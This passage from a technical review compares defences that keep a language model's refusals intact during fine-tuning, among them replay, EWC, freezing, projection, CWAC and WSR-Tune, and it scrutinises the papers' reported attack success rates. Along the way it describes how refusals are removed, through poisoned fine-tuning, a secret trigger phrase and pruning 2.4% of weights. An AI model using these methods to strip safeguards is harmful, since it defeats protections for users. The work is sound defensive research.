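where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the model's raw scores on a stored prompt and $z$ for the scores that the safety-trained model gave. Raw scores are the numbers that the model turns into probabilities, like the refusal logit in the one-weight model. Squared error in these scores does not shrink when the model is confident. With 10% harmful data, DER with a strength of 0.1 keeps the refusal at 99.98%. EWC needed a strength of about 210 for 99%, which held an unrelated weight to 30% of its distance. The two strengths are in different units, but DER does not resist that weight at all, provided that moving it leaves the answers to the stored prompts unchanged.

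For the same reason, DER's loss reflects the effect of weight changes however they combine. If a thousand weights move together, or the dormant pathway from the earlier example opens, the scores on the stored prompts change and the loss rises, while EWC's penalty reflects little or none of the damage.

Replay holds behaviour steady only on prompts like the stored ones, so a customer who trains the model to comply after a secret phrase might get past DER as easily as past EWC. Still, 250 stored refusals were enough to protect the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests, so the protection generalises to plainly worded requests.

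DER also worked with very few stored examples. On mathematics with 10% harmful data, cutting them from 250 to 50 raised its ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. This weakens much of EWC's appeal, which is that it doesn't require keeping old data. If each of the 50 answers is 200 tokens long, storing the raw scores for LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes 320 million numbers, while EWC needs seven billion importance weights to cover the full model. A provider that does its own safety training also already has the examples, and the privacy concern that often rules out replay hardly applies to harmful requests and refusals.

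Storing the raw scores seems to help, though less than replay itself does. With 10% harmful data, SafeInstr, an existing defence that only mixes safety examples into the customer's data, had an ASR of 5.8% on mathematics, 6.4% on reviews and 7.2% on code, compared with 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% for DER. There is little sign that adding Fisher information to replay benefits a provider. Refresh Learning, the only method in the study that combines the two, had the lowest ASR on harmless data, but DER came within a point of it on every task without Fisher information, and Refresh lost eight points of accuracy on reviews.

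DER also did well on two other models. After training on the mathematics problems, Mistral-7B had an ASR of 83.7% with plain fine-tuning, 12.5% with LwF and 7.1% with DER. LwF cut the model's mathematics score from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER left it at 48.2%. On the smaller Gemma-2B, the ASR was 78.8% with plain fine-tuning and 4.0% with DER.

### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

DER also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues tested the poisoned models on requests that look harmful but aren't, taken from three public collections, and used another classifier to detect refusals. After training on mathematics, the DER model refused 14.4% of them, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. After training on code, the DER model refused 16.1%, and the model trained with Lisa, which also uses stored safety data, refused 23.5%.

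The researchers think the extra safety data make these models more sensitive to anything that resembles harm. The choice of stored examples probably contributes. The original safety training included harmless lookalikes to prevent this problem, but DER stores only harmful requests with their refusals, so replay reinforces refusal without reinforcing helpful answers to the lookalikes. An obvious next step would be to store some of the lookalikes too.

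It is also unclear how much of the over-refusal is new, because the comparison omits the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. If that model already refused 14% of these harmless requests, DER only preserved an existing fault, as a method for preventing forgetting should. The low refusal rate after plain fine-tuning doesn't count in that method's favor, since a model that answers 76.7% of harmful requests will rarely refuse harmless ones.

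### AlignGuard-LoRA

Two other groups report much better results for penalties that they describe as Fisher-weighted. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, compute an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer that LoRA adapts and find its directions of highest curvature, which they treat as critical to safety. They then split the LoRA update $\Delta W$ into a part within those directions, $\Delta W_A$, and the remainder, $\Delta W_T$. The loss is

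$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2} \Delta W_A \rVert^2 + \lambda_T \lVert H^{1/2} \Delta W_T \rVert^2 + \lambda_{NC}\, E,$$

where $H$ is another matrix of weights and $E$ is meant to keep the two parts from interfering. Unlike EWC, the method uses whole directions instead of single weights, and it puts a separate penalty on the directions of low curvature, so few directions should be entirely free.

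In the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3 model on harmless text-summarisation data and tested it on their own benchmark, DriftCheck, which includes 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. The model refused 91.3% of these prompts before fine-tuning, 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training, and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard. They also report a loss of less than 0.4 points on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Taken at face value, these results are far better than anything EWC achieved in the tests by Alssum and colleagues.

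There are good reasons to doubt the refusal rate of 92.3%, because the reported results are inconsistent. In the abstract, Das and colleagues claim a reduction in drift of up to 50%, and they also describe the refusal rates as a 50% reduction where they report them. Halving a fall of 19.9 points would leave a refusal rate of about 81%, while 92.3% means no fall at all. Elsewhere, they compare choices of $H$ and report a refusal drift of 7.4% for the best one, which matches neither a halved fall nor the absence of one.

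One part of $E$, the squared cosine of the angle between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$, can't have worked as described. The method obtains $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$ by projecting the update onto a set of directions and taking the remainder, so they are always at right angles, and the term is always zero and has no effect on training. Yet the paper reports that removing it increased drift by 11.4%. Chance variation between runs might explain this increase, but then it might also explain the differences attributed to other components, including the 17% increase after removing the Fisher penalty.

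The paper is also unclear about which loss the Fisher was computed from. Most of it defines the Fisher from the loss on the customer's task, and one passage says that it does not come from safety gradients alone, but an appendix describes gradients on "alignment-sensitive tokens". A Fisher computed on summarisation would identify the weights that summarisation depends on. Penalising changes to those weights would hinder the new task, and there is no particular reason to expect that to protect refusals. Das and colleagues answer this by moving the weights along the steepest directions, which reduced refusals. But moving a model far enough along a steep direction of almost any loss is likely to damage several abilities at once.

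A grid search set the penalty strengths. The grid for $\lambda_A$ ran from 0.01 to 0.2, but the best value is given as 0.25 in a figure caption and as between 0.6 and 0.8 in the text about that figure. The search minimised a score from DriftCheck, which was also the final test, so the results probably overstate how well the method works even if every number is right. The paper shows at most that a tuned combination of penalties can preserve refusals during harmless training, and it does not convincingly isolate the Fisher penalty's effect.

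### Guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. IBM's Granite Guardian, with about two billion weights, refused 85% of the prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward. With the researchers' penalty, it refused 75% after the same training.

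They argue that EWC is incompatible with LoRA because LoRA freezes the original weights, although a penalty on the product $AB$ shows that the two can be combined. Their own method penalises changes in the guard's internal activations instead. It starts from 80 safety prompts, half of them harmful, and finds 32 directions in the activations of selected layers that capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along with other variation. During fine-tuning, the original and current guards both process these prompts, and the penalty is

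$$\sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat F_\ell \odot U_\ell^\top \left( h_\ell - h_\ell^{0} \right) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\ell$ and $h_\ell^0$ are the current and original activations in layer $\ell$, $U_\ell$ holds the chosen directions, and $\hat F_\ell$ weights each direction.

The researchers call these weights Fisher information, but they compute them as the average squared activation along each direction, without using gradients. A large weight means that activations are large along a direction, but the guard's decision may not depend on that direction. The method runs stored safety prompts through the old and new models and keeps their activations close, which makes it similar to DER. Its success on Granite Guardian is therefore better evidence for replay with distillation than for a Fisher-weighted penalty on parameter changes.

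The penalty strength started at 0.1 and was meant to adapt, rising when the task and safety gradients conflicted. Because of smoothing, each adjustment could raise it by only 2.5%, even if the two gradients were exactly opposed. The run had about 190 training steps with an adjustment every 20, so the strength could have reached 0.125 at most, or about 0.25 if each small batch counted as a step. In practice this was close to a fixed penalty, and the paper doesn't explain why it started at 0.1.

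With 20 prompts, a refusal rate of 75% means 15 refusals. The recovery from zero is too large to be chance, but the gains on the other two guards could be. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one after fine-tuning and to four with the penalty. Llama Guard went from one to three after fine-tuning and to five with the penalty. Counting refusal phrases is probably the wrong test for Llama Guard, which labels requests as safe or unsafe and doesn't need to decline them. That would explain why it scored only 5% before fine-tuning and appeared to become safer afterward.

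After fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's answers were incoherent or off topic, and the measured distance between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00. This looks more like a broken model than one that lost only its ability to refuse. The penalty may have prevented a general failure of training, which would be useful, but Alssum and colleagues were studying a different problem.

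A larger test on WildGuard used four public benchmarks, with another guard model as the judge. The attack success rate was 9.2% for the original model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The researchers attribute the improvement over the original model to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. But the penalty is lowest when the activations do not change, so it does not itself encourage a sharper boundary. Some interaction with the instruction training must have produced the gain, which may not recur with other data.

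The study doesn't report how well the guards learned from the new data, so we can't tell whether the penalty preserved safety by blocking learning, as EWC did on code. It also doesn't compare the weighted penalty with an unweighted one, although Hossain, Puppala and colleagues promise such tests in the introduction. They leave deliberately harmful training data to later work.

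## Freezing or projecting away from safety-critical weights

LLaMA2-7B still answered 44.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics with EWC, possibly because the penalty was too weak. Freezing rules out this problem for the weights it covers, because training cannot change them. It is equivalent to an infinite EWC penalty on changing the weights ranked as important and no penalty on changing the rest.

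Freezing works well when the weights are ranked correctly. In the earlier two-weight example, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.01, freezing the first weight lets the second move to 1. The old task's loss rises by 0.005 and the new task's loss ends at 0.5, almost the same as under EWC with $\lambda = 10$.

Projection extends freezing from single weights to directions in weight space. If $P$ projects onto the protected directions, training may only make changes $\delta$ for which $P\delta = 0$. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta^\top P \delta$ would enforce the same constraint in the limit $\lambda \to \infty$. The protection still depends on choosing the right directions, and Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can later steer training towards sensitive ones.

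If freezing fails to preserve refusals, we can't expect a softer penalty with the same ranking to succeed, because it lets even the important weights move. This inference could fail because studies of freezing usually rank weights by something other than the Fisher information, and because EWC slightly penalizes changes to low-ranked weights, which freezing leaves unconstrained.

### Removing weights and freezing them

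Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried both removing and freezing weights in Meta's Llama2-7B-chat. They ranked the weights with SNIP, a score from research on shrinking networks by deleting weights. For a weight $w_i$ and a loss $L$, it is

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left| w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \right|.$$

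The researchers estimated, to first order, how much the loss would change if each weight were set to zero. They did this on harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and again on ordinary instructions.

The weights that scored highest for refusals also mattered for other tasks. Removing them destroyed the refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly chance level. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that were important to refusals but not to ordinary instructions. Removing a set of these, amounting to 2.4% of the model's weights, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from about 0 to 0.92 and left accuracy at 0.51.

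They describe the model's usefulness as largely unaffected, which understates the loss. Guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, so the fall from 0.58 to 0.51 removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Even so, the model still worked at 0.51, and it had stopped refusing.

The natural defence is to freeze the important weights. Wei and colleagues froze a growing share of the model, starting with the weights most important to refusals, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca instructions, none of them chosen to be harmful.

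| Share of weights frozen (%) | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19.2 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 28.8 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Each figure comes from 100 harmful prompts, with refusals detected by matching stock phrases. The difference between 0.94 and 0.89 is five prompts and could be chance. The fall from 0.53 to 0.23 after ten examples is too large to be chance, so freezing delays the damage.

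If many weights contribute to each refusal, freezing some of them should delay the loss of refusals. Suppose 1,000 weights contribute equally and 670 are frozen. Each training step then lowers the refusal logit by about a third as much, so reaching the same point takes about three times as many steps. Freezing would help in a very short training run but make little difference in a longer one.

The smallest freeze, which fixed the top tenth of weights ranked by safety importance, probably covered nearly all the weights whose removal destroyed refusals, since those all ranked near the top. The ASR after 100 examples was still 0.94. The removal result shows that the model needs those weights to refuse, but not that freezing them is enough to preserve refusals.

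### Why necessary weights may not be sufficient

A model with three weights shows the difference. Let the refusal logit be

$$z = ab - c, \qquad a = 10,\quad b = 1,\quad c = 0.79.$$

The logit is 9.21, so the model refuses with probability 0.9999. Removing $a$ lowers the logit to −0.79 and the refusal probability to 0.31. Freezing $a$ doesn't prevent this drop, because training can reduce $b$ to zero with the same result. If $b$ is also frozen, training can still raise $c$ to 10, which lowers the refusal probability to 0.5.

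SNIP gives $a$ and $b$ equal scores and $c$ about a thirteenth as much, so a defender who froze the top two-thirds of this model's weights by score would leave $c$ free to change. The Fisher information gives $c$ the same importance as $a$, because a small change in either moves the logit equally. In general, SNIP ranks weights roughly by the EWC penalty for moving each one to zero, so it underrates small weights that an update could make much larger.

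So the failure of freezing under SNIP doesn't necessarily carry over to EWC. In this example, EWC would still resist changes to $c$, but only as weakly as in the one-weight model, where ordinary penalty strengths could not counteract training on compliant answers. Training on harmless data pushes less strongly against the penalty, which may be why EWC preserved some refusals in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues.

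Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. They take this hypothesis from earlier work on toxic language in a smaller model, and they did not trace any such pathway. A dormant pathway like the one in the earlier example could explain their results. Ordinary changes to existing weights could too, since even the largest freeze left about 2.2 billion weights trainable.

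### Freezing in later experiments

Two later studies found freezing more effective. In Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a harmless task gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 53.8% over plain and disguised harmful requests. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights lowered the ASR to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, respectively.

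The ranking may explain part of the difference. Kim, Won and colleagues scored each weight by the size of its gradient on safety data, without multiplying by the weight itself. This score is close to the square root of the empirical Fisher, so their result is a better guide to EWC than the one with SNIP. The training data and test prompts also differed, so the difference can't all be attributed to the score. Even with half the model frozen, nearly a fifth of the attacks succeeded.

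*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that freezes whole layers thought to be critical for safety. Over three harmless tasks, freezing cut Llama-2-7B-chat's share of unsafe responses from 52.5% to 24.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.8% to 38.3%. Freezing protected much less against poisoned data in a separate test on labelling film reviews, where the share of unsafe responses was 40.9% when 5% of the examples were harmful and 64.9% when half were.

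Freezing can therefore preserve a good part of a model's safety when the training data is harmless, if the ranking is reasonable and the provider accepts some loss of learning. But in none of these tests did freezing only a small set of weights make the model safe, and importance weights were attractive because they seemed to make that possible.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Safety might depend on a few directions in weight space, each combining many weights, rather than on individual weights. If so, removing the components along those directions from every update would protect safety without interfering with the customer's task. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to seven billion weights.

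They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the directions in which each weight matrix had changed most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on various data and split each new weight change into the part along those directions and the remainder. If the directions were specific to safety, the part along them should affect harmfulness much more than usefulness.

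It affected both. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Another model scored the harmfulness of Qwen's answers from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (safety-trained model) | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Random half of the directions | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Half that safety training changed most | 0.55 | 1.80 |
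| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

The directions that safety training had changed most made the update more effective both at teaching mathematics and at making the model harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, along which almost any training has a large effect.

Removing the targeted directions was a worse defence than removing random ones, because harmfulness fell no faster and mathematics accuracy fell faster.

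The alignment update does not isolate safety, because that stage also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also trained the base models on safe responses alone, and found the same pattern. They found it again when they used a different method of safety training and when they projected one layer at a time.

They also compared the main directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should share it, since one builds refusals and the other removes them. Instead, the closest match was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics training in the ordinary aligned models, and between safety training and mathematics training in the models trained only on safe responses.

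These tests rank directions by how far safety training moved the weights along them, rather than by how sensitive refusals are to movement in those directions. A small change in a steep direction can affect refusals more than a large change in a flat one. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences built from the difference between two models, but weaker evidence against a projection built from the Fisher information.

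### Separable weights and shared directions

These results are in tension with the removal experiment. Wei and colleagues found a small set of weights that refusals need and other abilities mostly don't, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions specific to safety.

Differences in what the two papers measured explain much of the tension between them. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, usefulness collapsed along with refusals, which is the same entanglement Ponkshe and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues found a separate safety region only after excluding every weight that also ranked high for ordinary instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues did not exclude the shared part, so their directions would include it even if a smaller, safety-only part existed.

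The operations also differ. Deleting weights tests which parts of the finished model its refusals rely on, whereas projecting an update tests which weight changes give new training its effect. Refusals could depend on a few separable weights even though training can undo them by changing almost any others, as the freezing table suggests.

I think this reading fits both studies, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A direct test would build directions from weights that matter to refusals but not to usefulness, project them out of a customer's update, and measure whether harmfulness falls faster than accuracy. The result might not change much for a provider, because even a cleanly separable region is of little use if freezing it doesn't stop the damage.

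### Constraining weights and activations together

Three replies from 2026 try to repair this kind of protection. In April, Peng, Zhang and colleagues proposed Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), arguing that constraining either weights or activations alone is not enough. An activation is the output that one part of the network passes to the next.

Take one layer with weights $W$, input $h$ and output $f(Wh)$. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

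$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \left( W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0 \right),$$

where the zeros mark the original values and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Holding the layer's weights fixed removes the second term, but the output still changes if the input does. Holding the activations fixed on a set of stored prompts leaves the weights free to change the output on other prompts.

The first half of this argument explains well why partial freezing fails, but it does not prove that every weight constraint must fail. For a given prompt, the activations depend only on the weights, so if no weight changed, no activation would change. A weight constraint lets activations change only if it leaves some weights free or holds them loosely. This happened in the three-weight model, where $a$ stayed at 10 and training lowered $b$.

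CWAC's weight constraint applies to only one matrix in each layer it protects, the last one in the block that processes each token separately. CWAC records the inputs $X$ that this matrix receives when the safety-trained model refuses harmful prompts. It then allows only weight changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W X \approx 0$, so the matrix's outputs for those inputs stay nearly the same.

This avoids two of EWC's weaknesses. It accounts for combinations of weights, which EWC's diagonal approximation misses, and it stays accurate as the weights move further because the condition doesn't use a quadratic approximation. But it works only while the matrix keeps receiving the same inputs, and changes to the model's other weights can alter those inputs.

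The second constraint is meant to catch such changes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. CWAC uses one to identify 100 features tied to refusals. During fine-tuning, it runs stored harmful prompts through the current model and penalises any change in those features. Like replay, this keeps measuring the old behaviour during training, so it partly repairs premise 4, that the new weights stay near the anchor. The projection repairs part of premise 3, which concerns the importance estimate.

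On harmless data, the average share of unsafe responses across three tasks fell from 52.5% to 10.8% for Llama-2-7B-chat, with no loss of accuracy, and from 64.5% to 24.2% for Mistral-7B. Another experiment used poisoned data, with Llama-2-7B-chat on film reviews.

| Harmful examples in the training data (%) | Unsafe responses, plain fine-tuning (%) | Unsafe responses, CWAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.7 | 10.5 |
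| 10 | 78.9 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 74.9 | 22.6 |
| 50 | 82.0 | 30.8 |

CWAC keeps most of its effect when some of the data oppose the old behaviour, but it protects less as the harmful share grows. A high learning rate does more damage. When Peng, Zhang and colleagues raised the rate to $10^{-4}$, the share of unsafe responses rose from 35% to 68% with CWAC and from 53% to 80% without it.

The claim that both constraints are necessary has weaker support. The next table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses across the three harmless tasks in a separate set of runs. These averages are recalculated from the individual task results because the published average for Llama-2 with only the weight constraint, 17.8%, doesn't match those results.

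| Model | Plain (%) | Weights only (%) | Activations only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Using both constraints helped clearly on Llama-3 and Gemma and slightly on Llama-2, but on Mistral the weight constraint did better by itself. The two constraints are complementary, but each is also useful alone, removing at least half of the unsafe responses.

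Peng, Zhang and colleagues write that CWAC applies only to open-source models, because it needs access to weights and activations. A provider has that access to its own models and could enforce the method on them, but it can't do so once a model is downloaded, so the practical half of premise 5 still fails for downloaded models.

### Choosing better coordinates

In October, Kim, Won and colleagues proposed WSR-Tune, which still uses freezing but changes what it freezes. They argue that safety is spread over many individual weights but becomes more concentrated when the same matrix is written in different coordinates.

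In the earlier example, the sum of two weights determines the output. Freezing only one weight doesn't protect the output, because the other can still change the sum. If we instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, we can freeze the sum to keep the output constant and leave the difference free for new learning.

WSR-Tune finds such coordinates from data. It collects the inputs that a layer receives on harmful requests with refusals and calculates the main directions $U$ in which those inputs vary. It then rewrites the layer's weights as

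$$\widetilde{W} = W U,$$

freezes the 10% of entries in $\widetilde{W}$ with the largest gradients on safety data, and trains the others. Each frozen entry fixes a combination of original weights. The method thus addresses premise 3, and in particular what the diagonal discards. It resembles half of Kronecker factoring, since it uses the structure of a layer's inputs but not of its outputs.

After training on school mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average ASR of 20.8% with no protection, 9.2% with 10% of the original weights frozen and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Its mathematics accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0%, respectively. Ordinary freezing with a good ranking therefore achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction in ASR. The new coordinates lowered ASR by about two more points and also lowered accuracy by about one and a half points.

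A gain of two percentage points may be within the noise. When the researchers varied the frozen share, the ASR was 5.6% at 20%, 8.1% at 30% and 5.3% at 40%, with no obvious reason for the higher figure at 30%. The gain was larger in their first comparison, on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, where freezing 10% gave an ASR of 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

Freezing 1% of the new coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%, with an attack success rate of 6.8%. Safety may be very concentrated in these coordinates, or freezing may contribute little there. Optimisers like Adam scale each coordinate's step separately, so changing the coordinates changes training even if nothing is frozen. A run with nothing frozen would have separated these explanations, but the smallest share tested was 1%.

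The researchers also measured how well each method singles out safety. On new data, the frozen part of the original coordinates covered 32% of the activation strength for safety examples and 29% for mathematics. In the new coordinates, the figures were 53% and 36%. This separation is better but still far from complete, as the experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues suggested it would be.

The WSR-Tune experiments used only harmless training data, including mathematics, medical and science questions, and news classification. In the main test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, even the unprotected model refused every plainly worded harmful request after fine-tuning, so all of the measured damage came from three kinds of disguised request. The result is useful for a provider with honest customers, but it is weak evidence about training that removes refusals outright and no evidence about poisoned data.

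### Spreading refusals over more neurons

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduces ABS-Align, a method that changes the safety-trained model itself. Because removing a few neurons can destroy refusals, ABS-Align continues safety training while gradually switching off the neurons that refusals depend on most, so the model has to learn to refuse with others. At the end, it switches the original neurons back on.

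The researchers then tried to remove the refusals by disabling neurons again. They scored answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how much useful harmful detail they gave, and kept the highest score for each request over several rounds. The average fell from 0.81 to 0.11 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.71 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. Tripling the number of rounds raised these averages only to 0.25 and 0.27.

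A comparison on the Gemma model suggests that the benefit comes from switching off the right neurons. Extra safety training alone gave a score of 0.52, and switching off random neurons gave 0.50. The full method also helped with disguised requests, although its training data contained none. Across ten kinds of disguise, the share of requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered fell from 48% to 18%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 4% on Gemma and fell from 5% to 1% on Llama, though the training data included harmless prompts from the same collection as the test.

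Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested disabled neurons, altered activations and disguised prompts, but not later fine-tuning, and they place adversarial fine-tuning outside their threat model. Resistance to removal may not carry over to fine-tuning, because Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning undoes refusals even when the weights that removal would target are frozen.

ABS-Align relates most closely to premise 3 of the five, because it makes refusals less dependent on a few weights that an importance estimate has to get right. It could also make EWC's diagonal less accurate, because the diagonal underestimates the effect of coordinated changes more when a refusal depends on more weights. We don't know whether real models behave this way, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not directly measure how widely the refusals had spread.
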